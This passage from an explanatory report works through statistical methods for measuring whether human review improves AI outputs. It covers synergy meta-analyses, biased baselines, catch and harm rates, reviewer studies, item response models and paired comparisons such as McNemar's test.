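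| Human alone | 0.64 (370 effects) | 0.53 (1,955 effects) |
| Better of the two | −0.23 (370 effects) | −0.35 (171 effects) |
| AI alone | 0.30 (370 effects) | No figure in the paper |

The pattern looks the same as in 2024, but the two figures for 2026 rest on different sets of studies. Unlike in 2024, a paper could qualify without testing the AI alone, and most papers didn't test it. The augmentation figure comes from 451 experiments. The synergy figure comes from 54, which supplied less than 9% as many effects. We therefore can't say that the same collaborations improved people's work by 0.53 standard deviations and fell 0.35 short of the better partner. The paper warns that experiments that tested the AI alone may differ systematically from the rest. For example, researchers may be more likely to test the AI alone on tasks it can complete without help.

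The paper lists the comparison with AI alone as a secondary outcome but doesn't give the result. That result should be no lower than about −0.35, because AI alone can't do better than the better of human alone and AI alone. It could still be positive or negative, since the two figures were 0.53 apart in 2024.

The synergy estimate is also sensitive to unusual experiments. When the team excluded 8 outliers among the 54, the estimate shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but stayed significantly below zero. Errors in the automated extraction seem a smaller concern. An AI agent using a different company's model rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size.

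### Why the better of the two is a biased baseline

Researchers usually pick the better of the two after seeing the scores, and the higher score is partly luck. Suppose a person and an AI system are both truly 70% accurate, and a researcher tests each independently on 100 questions. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. On average, the higher of the two scores exceeds the true accuracy by the standard deviation divided by √π, or about 2.6 points.

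The baseline therefore averages about 72.6%. If the person and the AI system are also 70% accurate together, working together will seem to lower accuracy by 2.6 points on average. Their joint score would beat both separate scores in only about three tests out of ten.

The bias shrinks with longer tests, and it almost disappears when one of the two is clearly better:

| True accuracy (human, AI) | Questions each | Average of the higher score | Bias (points) |
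|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70% | 25 | 75.2% | 5.2 |
| 70%, 70% | 100 | 72.6% | 2.6 |
| 70%, 70% | 400 | 71.3% | 1.3 |
| 65%, 75% | 100 | 75.2% | 0.2 |

Vaccaro and colleagues picked the baseline this way in each experiment, so some of the −0.23 may be bias, though it is hard to say how much. The human-alone score is usually an average over many participants, which reduces the effect of luck. In many experiments the human and AI scores were also far apart, so luck was less likely to determine which one became the baseline.

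Splitting experiments by whether the human or the AI scored higher has a similar problem. The AI was merely lucky in some of the experiments where it scored higher, so the human contribution there looks worse than it was. It was unlucky in some of the experiments where the human scored higher, and there the human contribution looks better than it was.

Comparing reviewed outputs with the AI-alone outputs avoids the bias if the analyst commits to that baseline before seeing the scores. An analyst who needs the better of human alone and AI alone can use half of the questions to choose it and the other half to measure its accuracy.

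The comparison also depends on which questions happen to be on the test. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others, in which 1,621 people gave 65,840 answers, some with advice from an AI system. In the original analysis, people with AI advice did better on average than either people or the AI alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a random sample of all those the researchers could have asked, the advantage over the better of the two held up on two tasks that involved judging the sentiment of texts, but not on questions from a law school admission test. Recruiting more people doesn't solve this problem if they all answer the same few questions.

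### An inventory game in which people improved on the AI

A human and an AI working together sometimes outperform either one alone. In a classroom experiment, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 participants manage the stock of three fashion products, using real sales data. Each period, they decided how much to order without knowing future demand. Unsold stock cost money to hold, and unmet demand meant lost sales.

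Profits aren't directly comparable between products that differ in demand and margin. The researchers therefore divided each profit by the most that anyone could have earned, and replaced negative results with zero:

normalised reward = max( 0, profit ÷ (profit margin per unit × total demand) )

For example, if customers want 1,000 units with a margin of 5 euros each, the ideal profit is 5,000 euros, and a player who makes 2,670 euros scores 0.534. The divisor is the same whoever makes the decisions, so on a single product it can't change who did better. Replacing negative results with zero stops one disastrous game from dominating the average, but a reviewer who turned a small loss into a large one would lose no points.

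Each participant played one product under each of three arrangements, in random combinations. The researchers also ran a standard ordering formula and a language model on the same products without any human involvement:

| Who decides | Average normalised reward |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who sees the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model that sees the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
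| Person who sees both recommendations and the model's reasoning | 0.534 |
| Language model, with optional guidance from a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who made the final decision with the language model's help scored 0.534, compared with 0.482 for the model alone. This difference of 0.052, or 11%, is the one that matters for review. The better of human alone and model alone scored 0.484, slightly more than the model, because the researchers picked the better option separately for each product.

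Part of the gain came from noticing orders that would never arrive. The formula kept counting them as stock on its way, and the language model didn't always correct for this. But when people only gave the language model occasional guidance, the average was lower than when it worked alone.

The experiment covered only three products, so the result may not carry over to others. Participants in the "human alone" condition saw the formula's recommendation, so they weren't working entirely unaided. This affects the claim of synergy, but not the comparison with the language model.

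The result also depends on whether the baseline is the better of the two for the group or for each individual. Baek and colleagues estimated how much participants gained, on average, over the better of the AI's score and their own score without it. The gains for the three products were 0.048, −0.012 and 0.022, an average of about 0.02, compared with 0.05 over the group baseline. The individual baseline is higher because participants who would beat the AI raise it, while those who would do worse can't lower it below the AI's score. Some of those high scores reflect skill, but each score comes from one game, so some reflect luck, and picking the better of the two again introduces bias.

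Riedl and Weidmann found that people who could discuss the questions with AI also did better than either people or AI alone. They used data from 667 people who answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two older language models. People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B 39%. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

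GPT-4o therefore seems the better partner when the baseline is humans alone. Adding the gains to the human-alone accuracy of 55.5% suggests an accuracy of roughly 80% with GPT-4o and 72% with Llama. On these rough figures, people added about 9 points to GPT-4o's accuracy and about 33 to Llama's. A researcher could make the human contribution look almost four times as large by choosing the weaker model. The participants were also conversing with the AI instead of checking a finished output.

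### Does feedback change the result?

Reviewers can learn when to trust an AI system only if they find out when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 meta-analysis looks pessimistic because most of its experiments gave participants no chance to learn. They recorded how the experiments in all 74 of its papers were set up. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback.

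Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy with and without feedback:

| Experiments | g without feedback | g with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Those in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

The ranges are 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. Across all experiments, the evidence that feedback makes a difference is weak. It is much stronger for experiments with explanations, perhaps because feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe, but only 24 effects came from experiments with both feedback and explanations.

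None of the experiments randomly varied whether participants received feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for the pattern. Berger and colleagues checked for this by adding the characteristics from the original meta-analysis to their model one at a time, and the direction of the effects stayed the same. They still call for experiments that vary feedback directly. They also measured synergy, not the gain over AI alone.

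Still, a one-day trial with newly recruited reviewers may underestimate what they could add after months of seeing outcomes. The experts at the pharmaceutical company made better forecasts after feedback and training. Forecasters can get such feedback easily because the sales figures arrive anyway, but a person who checks AI-written legal summaries may never find out which errors they missed.

### What a pooled average can predict

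I² is the percentage of the variation between effect sizes that doesn't come from sampling error. In the 2024 meta-analysis, it was 93.8% for augmentation, 97.7% for synergy and 99.3% for the comparison with AI alone. In the 2026 update, it was 92.9% for augmentation and 93.8% for synergy. Nearly all of the variation therefore reflects real differences between experiments in things like the task, the people and the AI system.

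I² doesn't measure how far apart the true effects are. If every experiment recruited ten times as many people, sampling error would shrink and I² would rise, even though the true effects hadn't changed. The variance of the true effects, τ², is more useful here, and Vaccaro and colleagues report it in their supplement. Assuming that the true effects follow a normal distribution, it gives a rough idea of what to expect from a new experiment:

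| Baseline | Pooled g | τ² | Range of 95% of true effects | Share of true effects above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.64 | 0.40 | −0.6 to 1.9 | 84% |
| AI alone | 0.30 | 4.25 | −3.7 to 4.3 | 56% |
| Better of the two | −0.23 | 1.19 | −2.4 to 1.9 | 42% |

These ranges are far wider than the confidence intervals because a confidence interval covers only the uncertainty about the average. The average for synergy is very probably negative, yet about four in ten true effects would be positive. A simple count of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored on accuracy supports this, with 44% positive against the better of the two and 52% against AI alone.

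Knowing whether the human or the AI is stronger alone narrows the prediction only slightly. Among the 249 effects where the AI was stronger, τ² was still 1.25. By the same calculation, people would improve on the AI alone in about a third of such cases, even though the average effect was a loss of half a standard deviation.

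## Errors corrected, errors introduced and task difficulty

How much human review adds depends partly on the AI system's error rate. When every output is either right or wrong, a reviewer can change accuracy only by correcting a wrong output or making a right one wrong. The error rate determines how many chances the reviewer has to do each, so the same person can improve one system's outputs and make another's worse.

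### The catch-and-harm identity

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that review makes right, and the harm rate is the share of right AI outputs that review makes wrong. Suppose a reviewer with a catch rate of 40% and a harm rate of 5% checks 1,000 outputs from an AI system that is wrong 20% of the time:

| | Right after review | Wrong after review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-alone output right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
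| AI-alone output wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 840 | 160 | 1,000 |

The reviewer fixes 80 outputs and spoils 40, so accuracy rises by 4 percentage points, from 80% to 84%. The other 880 outputs are equally right or wrong in both versions and drop out of the comparison. In general:

gain in accuracy = AI error rate × catch rate − (1 − AI error rate) × harm rate

This holds for any batch of right-or-wrong outputs and any review method, because it only counts outputs. Replacing a wrong answer with a different wrong answer doesn't count as a catch.

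Now suppose the organisation buys a better AI system that is wrong only 5% of the time, and the reviewer's two rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer fixes 20 of the 50 wrong ones and spoils, on average, 47.5 of the 950 right ones. Review therefore lowers accuracy from 95% to 92.25%.

The reviewer's success rate also changes. With the first system, 67% of the changes that mattered were improvements (80 out of 120), compared with 30% with the second (20 out of 67.5). A success rate like the household goods planners' 57% therefore depends on the software as well as the people.

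### The break-even ratio

Review raises accuracy when the first term of the identity is larger than the second. Dividing both terms by the AI error rate and the harm rate gives the condition:

catch rate ÷ harm rate > (1 − AI error rate) ÷ AI error rate

The right-hand side is the number of right outputs for every wrong one:

| AI error rate | Catch rate ÷ harm rate must exceed | Highest harm rate allowed if the reviewer catches every error |
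|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 | 67% |
| 20% | 4 | 25% |
| 10% | 9 | 11% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.3% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0% |

The reviewer in the example has a ratio of 8, which is enough at an error rate of 20% but not at 5%. Their break-even error rate is the harm rate divided by the sum of the two rates, or 5 ÷ 45, which is about 11%. The same arithmetic helps explain why adding people lowered performance on average in the 2024 meta-analysis when the AI alone outperformed the people alone.

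It also limits how far the net share of errors removed carries over to a newer model. That share is the catch rate minus the harm rate times the number of right outputs per wrong one. For this reviewer, it is 20% with the first system and −55% with the second.

At a 5% error rate, raising the harm rate by one point lowers accuracy as much as raising the catch rate by 19 points increases it. An organisation that tests its reviewers only on planted errors measures the catch rate but not the harm rate, which matters more when the AI is usually right. This analysis assumes that a missed error and an introduced error are equally bad, and it leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time.

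### Rates measured in actual review

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. On each screen, workers saw a table from a report and a suggested value, and judged whether the value was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions by hand, so they controlled which ones were wrong and why. They scored each participant on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value.

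How many errors participants caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

| Error in the suggested value | Share of participants who flagged it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or made-up number, such as two digits confused | 82% |
| Real number from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | About 77% |
| Number that the task's rules excluded | 31% |

An error counts as caught in these figures if the participant flagged it, and only half of the participants also had to supply the right value. Participants would probably have fixed a smaller share of the errors than they flagged.

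One of the three correct values was also hard to judge because participants had to know two ways of reporting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% accepted it, so the harm rate on that item was 79%.

Participants judged about 67% of the seven values correctly, compared with 43% for someone who accepted everything. If each kind of error appeared once, counting wrong years and wrong categories separately, the average catch rate was about 67% and the harm rate must have been about 33%, mostly because of that one table. At these rates, participants would have lowered accuracy by 23 points if the AI system had been wrong 10% of the time. A harm rate based on three items is too unreliable to apply elsewhere, but the calculation shows that a gain of 24 points means little when more than half of the outputs were wrong to begin with.

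The high error rate also affects two of the study's other findings. Half of the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values. Beck and colleagues see the extra work as a risk because it discourages corrections. But accuracy didn't fall, even though 57% of the values were wrong and accuracy therefore depended more on catching errors than on keeping correct values. With an AI system that is usually right, the same trade-off should raise accuracy.

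Participants with negative attitudes to AI were more accurate than enthusiasts. They caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct values. Suspicion improves accuracy when most suggestions are wrong, so sceptics may not be the best reviewers for an organisation with a good AI system.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used a more realistic error rate of 25%. In its first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, after a free-form conversation with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The researchers had recorded the model's direct answers beforehand, and 192 of those 768 answers were wrong. Participants answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, against 75% for the model alone, which implies a harm rate of about 18%. The catch rate was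 about twice the harm rate, but at a 25% error rate it had to be three times the harm rate for participants to match the model's accuracy.

Some of the 72 catches had little to do with good checking. In 20 of them, the model had argued for the right answer. Another 12 had other explanations, such as an apparent misclick. In the remaining 40, or 21% of the model's errors, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies or pieced together the answer from several of them. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options. They did better than the other half on the questions the model had got wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more.

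The second study was closer to ordinary review because participants checked finished answers. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, showed them 48 questions with answers written by GPT-4, and told them that the answers were correct most of the time. Participants spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written.

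After this work, the freelancers were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, compared with 75% for GPT-4's answers. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. If three of the four claims in a wrong answer are correct, a reader who checks them may trust the answer more. Offering the second wave of participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't remove the effect.

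Overall accuracy isn't enough to calculate the catch rate and the harm rate. A 1-point loss at a 25% error rate could result from a catch rate of 11% and a harm rate of 5%, or from 41% and 15%. The freelancers' scores vary so little (a standard deviation of about two questions out of 48) that most of them probably kept GPT-4's answer most of the time. Ten other freelancers, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

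### When the mix of tasks changes

The emissions study had catch rates of 82% and 31% within a single task, so an average catch rate describes only one particular mix of errors. Suppose an invented firm has routine documents and unusual ones:

| | AI error rate | Catch rate | Harm rate | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine documents | 5% | 80% | 2% | +2.1 points |
| Unusual documents | 30% | 20% | 10% | −1.0 point |

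In a pilot, 80% of the documents are routine. The pooled AI error rate is 10%, the pooled catch rate is 44%, the pooled harm rate is 3.2%, and review raises accuracy by 1.5 points. The firm then automates most of its routine work elsewhere, so 70% of the remaining documents are unusual and the AI error rate rises to 22.5%. With the new error rate and the pilot's pooled catch and harm rates, the identity gives a predicted gain of 7.4 points, but review actually lowers accuracy by 0.1 points.

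The identity holds exactly for both task mixes. The mistake was to assume that the pilot's catch and harm rates would stay the same. When errors become more common because the work is harder, reviewers may be worse at finding them. Reporting the rates separately for each kind of task avoids this mistake, provided each kind has enough errors to measure a catch rate.

People and AI systems often struggle with the same items. Riedl and Weidmann used public data in which people and two AI models had answered the same 396 test questions, the models 50 times each. The difficulty of a question for people correlated at 0.40 with its difficulty for GPT-4o, and at 0.58 with its difficulty for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Where difficulty overlaps, the AI's errors tend to fall on questions that reviewers also find hard, so the catch rate will be lower than the reviewers' average accuracy suggests.

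### When reviewers expect few errors

The catch rate can also fall because errors become rare, even if each one is as easy to spot as before. Researchers who study X-ray reading and baggage screening call this the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew what share of each block was cancerous. When that share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average.

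A majority vote of seven students made the misses slightly more common. Voting helps when each person is more likely than not to be right, and here they weren't. False alarms became rarer as cancerous cells became rarer. The students labelled images rather than reviewing AI outputs, but if reviewers behave similarly, a better AI system would lower both their catch rate and their harm rate. The loss of 2.75 points in the first example might then be smaller in practice, because a reviewer who expects few errors would leave more right answers alone.

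Letting some errors through can be sensible. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who chooses how long to check each draft. In its main example, finding an error, if there is one, takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it adds 600 minutes of work later. Catching an error therefore saves 590 minutes after the repair.

Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute on average. The expected saving is the chance that an undiscovered error remains, times the one-in-five chance per minute of finding it, times 590. This equals 1 minute when the chance of a remaining error is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. The AI system's error rate doesn't appear in this calculation, so the reviewer should always stop at the same point:

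| AI error rate | Minutes spent checking | Errors left after review | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 | 0.85% | 96% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 0.85% | 83% |
| 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% | 58% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.5% | 0% |

In this model, a better AI system saves the reviewer time but doesn't improve the final output until it is so good that the reviewer stops checking altogether. A falling catch rate therefore doesn't prove that the reviewer is careless. By assumption, repairs always succeed and the reviewer never spoils a correct draft, so the model's harm rate is zero.

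It also assumes that the reviewer knows the AI's true error rate. If they believe the rate is a tenth of what it is, ten times as many errors get through, as long as they still check at all. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, checking briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When he told it that the drafts had a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. It is unclear whether people would react as strongly. In the emissions study, it made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, although three may be too few to change anyone's expectations.

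An organisation can influence how many errors reviewers expect. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the real task at 20% but varied it in the practice images, on which workers received feedback. Workers whose practice images were half cancerous missed fewer of the real cases but raised more false alarms. The equivalent for AI review would be to add outputs with known errors to the reviewer's queue. That should raise the catch rate, but when the AI is usually right, even a small rise in the harm rate can cancel the benefit.

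### Item response models

Splitting tasks into routine and unusual ones is a crude way to account for difficulty. Item response models, which come from educational testing, estimate the difficulty of every item and the ability of every person at the same time. The simplest version is:

log-odds of a right answer = person's ability − item's difficulty

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds used earlier. They are 0 when the chance of a right answer is 50%, positive above that and negative below it. A person with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering an item with a difficulty of 0, a 50% chance if the difficulty is 1, and a 27% chance if it is 2.

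The model estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. This works even if people see different items, as long as their sets of items overlap enough to connect them. A reviewer who gets 60% right on hard cases can therefore get a higher ability estimate than a colleague who gets 80% right on easy ones, which comparing their raw scores would miss.

A gain in log-odds is harder to interpret than a gain in percentage points, because its effect depends on the starting point. Here is a gain of 1 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7:

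| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 13 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

Even if the estimated improvement on this scale were the same for everyone, the predicted number of extra right answers would vary widely. An organisation needs to convert the result back into points for its own mix of items before deciding whether to pay for review.

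### Ability alone and ability with AI

Riedl and Weidmann used a model of this kind to separate people's ability to work alone from their ability to work with AI. Each of the 667 participants answered three of the 396 questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or Llama, which the original experimenters had assigned at random. Their model also gave each question two difficulties, one for people alone and one for people with AI.

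This is where the gains of 24 points with GPT-4o and 16 with Llama come from. They are estimates that account for who answered which question, not differences between raw averages. Their uncertainty ranges overlap, so GPT-4o's advantage as a partner is less certain than its much higher accuracy alone would suggest.

A model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, predicted unseen answers better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34. It was 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone, whose solo ability could be measured more precisely. People who do well alone therefore tend to do well with AI, but not reliably enough to choose people based only on their solo performance.

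The paper also estimates how often AI changed the outcome. Of the questions that people would have got wrong alone, they got roughly 70% right with GPT-4o and 60% with Llama. Of those they would have got right alone, they got about 15% wrong with GPT-4o and 21% with Llama. These rates measure how the AI changed people's answers, whereas catch and harm rates measure how people changed the AI's. With GPT-4o, most of the changes from right to wrong happened on questions that GPT-4o itself got right.

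Answers changed more often on harder questions, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong. With GPT-4o, 19% of answers changed from wrong to right on the easiest tenth of questions, compared with 38% on the hardest tenth. Changes from right to wrong rose from 7% to 10%.

Participants in this study asked an AI for help with questions they had to answer themselves, and could follow up as often as they liked. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, but a reviewer who is only asked to approve a finished output may not get that benefit.

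### Advice that people could not question

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same approach to the 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people saw an AI system's answer and its confidence, often with an explanation, before giving their own answer. Participants were answering questions, not approving outputs, so this is also assistance, but it is closer to review than a conversation is because they couldn't discuss the answer with the AI.

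The AI system gave everyone the same answers, and 23 of its 120 answers were wrong. The catch and harm rates below follow from the accuracies that the paper reports:

| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Law school test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI error rate | 16% | 16% | 35% |
| People alone: right on items the AI got wrong | 81% | 86% | 59% |
| People with AI: right on those items (catch rate) | 70% | 73% | 44% |
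| People with AI: wrong on items the AI got right (harm rate) | 5% | 8% | 17% |
| Gain over AI alone | +7.2 points | +4.9 points | +4.3 points |

Despite these gains, people with AI did worse than people working alone on all 23 items that the AI got wrong. Seeing a wrong answer made it harder to find the right one. The difficulty of the items can't explain the gap, because people working alone did about as well on these items as on the rest.

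The researchers compared real teams with an ideal team that uses the AI's answer whenever it is right and otherwise uses the answer of a person working alone. Real teams achieved 38%, 36% and 21% of the ideal team's gain over the better of the person and the AI.

The teams' advantage over their better member generalised to new questions on the two sets of reviews (3.6 and 4.8 points) but not on the law school test. The estimate for that test was similar (4.2 points), but its 95% range was wide (−2.1 to 9.9) because the test had only 20 questions, 7 of which the AI got wrong. The losses on questions the AI got wrong generalised on all three tasks.

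Participants also differed in how much they deferred to the AI. To measure this, the researchers gave each person two scores in the item response model. A higher judgement score raises the log-odds of a right answer on every item. A higher deference score raises them when the AI is right and lowers them by the same amount when it is wrong. A more deferential person therefore has lower catch and harm rates. On the beer reviews and the law school test, people varied nearly as much in deference as in judgement.

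Which of two people makes the better reviewer can then depend on the AI system. Take someone with the average rates for the beer reviews, a catch rate of 73% and a harm rate of 8%. Someone equally skilled but more deferential, by one standard deviation, would have rates of roughly 58% and 4.3%. If those rates stayed the same with other AI systems, the gains over the AI alone would be:

| AI error rate | Average person | More deferential person |
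|---|---|---|
| 30% | +16.3 points | +14.4 points |
| 16% | +5.0 points | +5.7 points |
| 5% | −4.0 points | −1.2 points |

### Knowing which outputs to question

Reviewers could avoid much of this trade-off if they knew which outputs were likely to be wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how well an AI system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. In their model, a person keeps the AI's answer when its confidence is high enough and uses their own answer otherwise. The two rates are then:

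- catch rate = share of wrong AI answers with low confidence × chance that the person is right
- harm rate = share of right AI answers with low confidence × chance that the person is wrong

Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and sets the cut-off as well as possible. Using the paper's formula, here are two invented AI systems:

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 75% | 80% |
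| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 92% | 64% |
| Catch rate | 57% | 14% |
| Harm rate | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Accuracy with the person | 86% | 81% |

The less accurate system gives the better final result, because its confidence directs the person to the right outputs. The formula assumes that people know how reliable they and the AI are, and that their errors are unrelated to the AI's. In an experiment, 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common on a screen, and the results supported the prediction that more informative confidence leads to better decisions.

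A reviewer's disagreement is also informative, even when it isn't strong enough to overrule the AI. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the most that human judgements could add by comparing two ideal decision-makers, one who sees only the AI's predictions and one who also sees the human judgements. Unlike the ideal team in the advice experiment, neither knows in advance when the AI is wrong.

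For the first reviewer in this section, with a catch rate of 40% and a harm rate of 5%, whether the ideal decision-maker sides with the reviewer depends on the AI system's error rate. If the outputs are yes-or-no answers, either the reviewer or the AI must be right whenever they disagree. At an AI error rate of 20%, the reviewer is right in 67% of the disagreements, so the ideal decision-maker accepts the reviewer's changes. At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer is right in only 30% of them, so the ideal decision-maker always keeps the AI's answer. The disputed outputs are still six times as likely to be wrong as the average output in that case, so the organisation could send them for a second check instead of accepting the reviewer's changes.

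## Comparing the same output before and after review

An organisation that keeps the versions of each output from before and after review can score both and analyse the differences, which is called a paired comparison. A hard item usually lowers both scores, so much of the effect of difficulty cancels out in the difference. The pairs also provide the counts of fixed and broken outputs used in the catch-and-harm identity.

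### Setting up the comparison

1. Save each AI-alone output before the reviewer opens it.
2. Save the reviewed version under the same item number, along with the task and the reviewer's name. Include outputs that the reviewer left unchanged.
3. Remove tracked changes, comments and anything else that reveals which version is which, and shuffle the versions.
4. Have graders who took no part in the review score both versions by the same standard.
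5. Subtract the AI-alone score from the reviewed score for each item, and analyse the differences.

If the two versions are identical, one grade is enough and the difference is zero. Grading the same text twice would only add noise.

The saved output must be the one the reviewer saw, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise due to the choice of test questions from the noise due to variation in a model's answers to the same question. In comparisons of two models on the same questions, the variation in answers usually contributed more. The reviewer starts from one particular answer, so any luck in that answer affects both versions and mostly cancels. An organisation that does not save the originals and generates replacements later loses this advantage.

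Blinding the graders in step 3 is difficult. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes a study of 20 replies to patients' messages, half by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. Health professionals correctly identified 73% of the AI's replies and 50% of the doctors', so the blinding was imperfect. A lightly edited draft is probably harder to tell from the original than an AI's reply is from a doctor's. Asking graders to guess which version they saw, after they have scored it, shows how well the blinding worked.

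### How much precision pairing adds

The standard error measures how much an average would typically vary if we repeated the study with new items. For a paired comparison, it depends on the variance of the differences:

variance of difference = SD₁² + SD₂² − 2 × correlation × SD₁ × SD₂

standard error = √( variance of difference ÷ number of pairs )

SD₁ and SD₂ are the standard deviations of the AI-alone and reviewed scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for comparing two language models on the same questions. It also works for comparing outputs before and after review.

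Suppose both standard deviations are 10 and the correlation is 0.9. The variance of the difference is 100 + 100 − 180 = 20, so 100 pairs give a standard error of √(20 ÷ 100), or 0.45. With two separate samples of 100 outputs, nothing cancels, and the standard error is √(200 ÷ 100), or 1.41. The benefit depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation | Standard error with 100 pairs | Size of each separate sample for the same precision |
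|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 10,000 |

Reviewers who change little produce high correlations. If they rewrite most outputs from scratch, the correlation may be low, and pairing helps less.

Miller also gives a formula for planning the study. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect at the usual 5% significance level, it comes to:

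number of pairs = 7.85 × variance of difference ÷ (smallest effect worth detecting)²

Detecting a gain of 1 point in this example takes 157 pairs, or 1,570 outputs in each of two separate samples.

### Errors in different units

Taking logarithms before subtracting removes the units:

ln(reviewed error) − ln(AI-alone error) = ln( reviewed error ÷ AI-alone error )

Averaging these differences over the tasks and exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean of the ratios. AvgRelMAE is therefore a paired comparison of log MAEs, weighted by the number of items.

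The log differences also give a confidence interval for the ratio. Suppose their unweighted average over 50 tasks is −0.105, with a standard error of 0.03. The geometric mean ratio is exp(−0.105), or 0.90. The 95% confidence interval on the log scale runs from −0.164 to −0.046, which converts to ratios of 0.85 to 0.95, or a 5% to 15% reduction in the typical error.

### Right-or-wrong outputs

McNemar's test is the standard paired test for outputs that are either right or wrong. It uses only the outputs that review fixed or broke:

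z = (fixed − broken) ÷ √(fixed + broken)

If review made no difference on balance, each of these outputs would be equally likely to be a fix or a break, like a coin toss. The formula compares the surplus of fixes over breaks with the surplus that coin tosses typically produce. Values of z beyond about 2 in either direction would rarely occur by chance.

The reviewer who fixed 80 of 1,000 outputs and broke 40 raised accuracy from 80% to 84%, which gives a z of 40 ÷ √120, or about 3.65. Luck alone would produce a result this extreme about three times in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 1.9 to 6.1 points. If the two accuracies had come from separate samples of 1,000 outputs each, z would be only 2.3 and the interval would be 0.6 to 7.4 points.

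Wang derives the same formula for comparing two models and shows that the bootstrap gives nearly the same answer. The bootstrap draws new samples from the data, each the same size as the original and with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result varies between them.

McNemar's test doesn't use the 880 outputs that were right both times or wrong both times. If the reviewer had fixed 80 outputs and broken 40 out of 100,000, z would still be 3.65, but the gain in accuracy would be 0.04 percentage points, which is hardly worth paying for. The test also counts a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose as one error each.

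Small pilots need more care. With 8 fixed and 4 broken out of 100 outputs, the gain is again 4 points, but z is 1.15. The usual conversion from z gives a 25% probability of a result at least this extreme if review made no difference. An exact calculation, which treats the 12 fixed or broken outputs as coin tosses, gives 39%.

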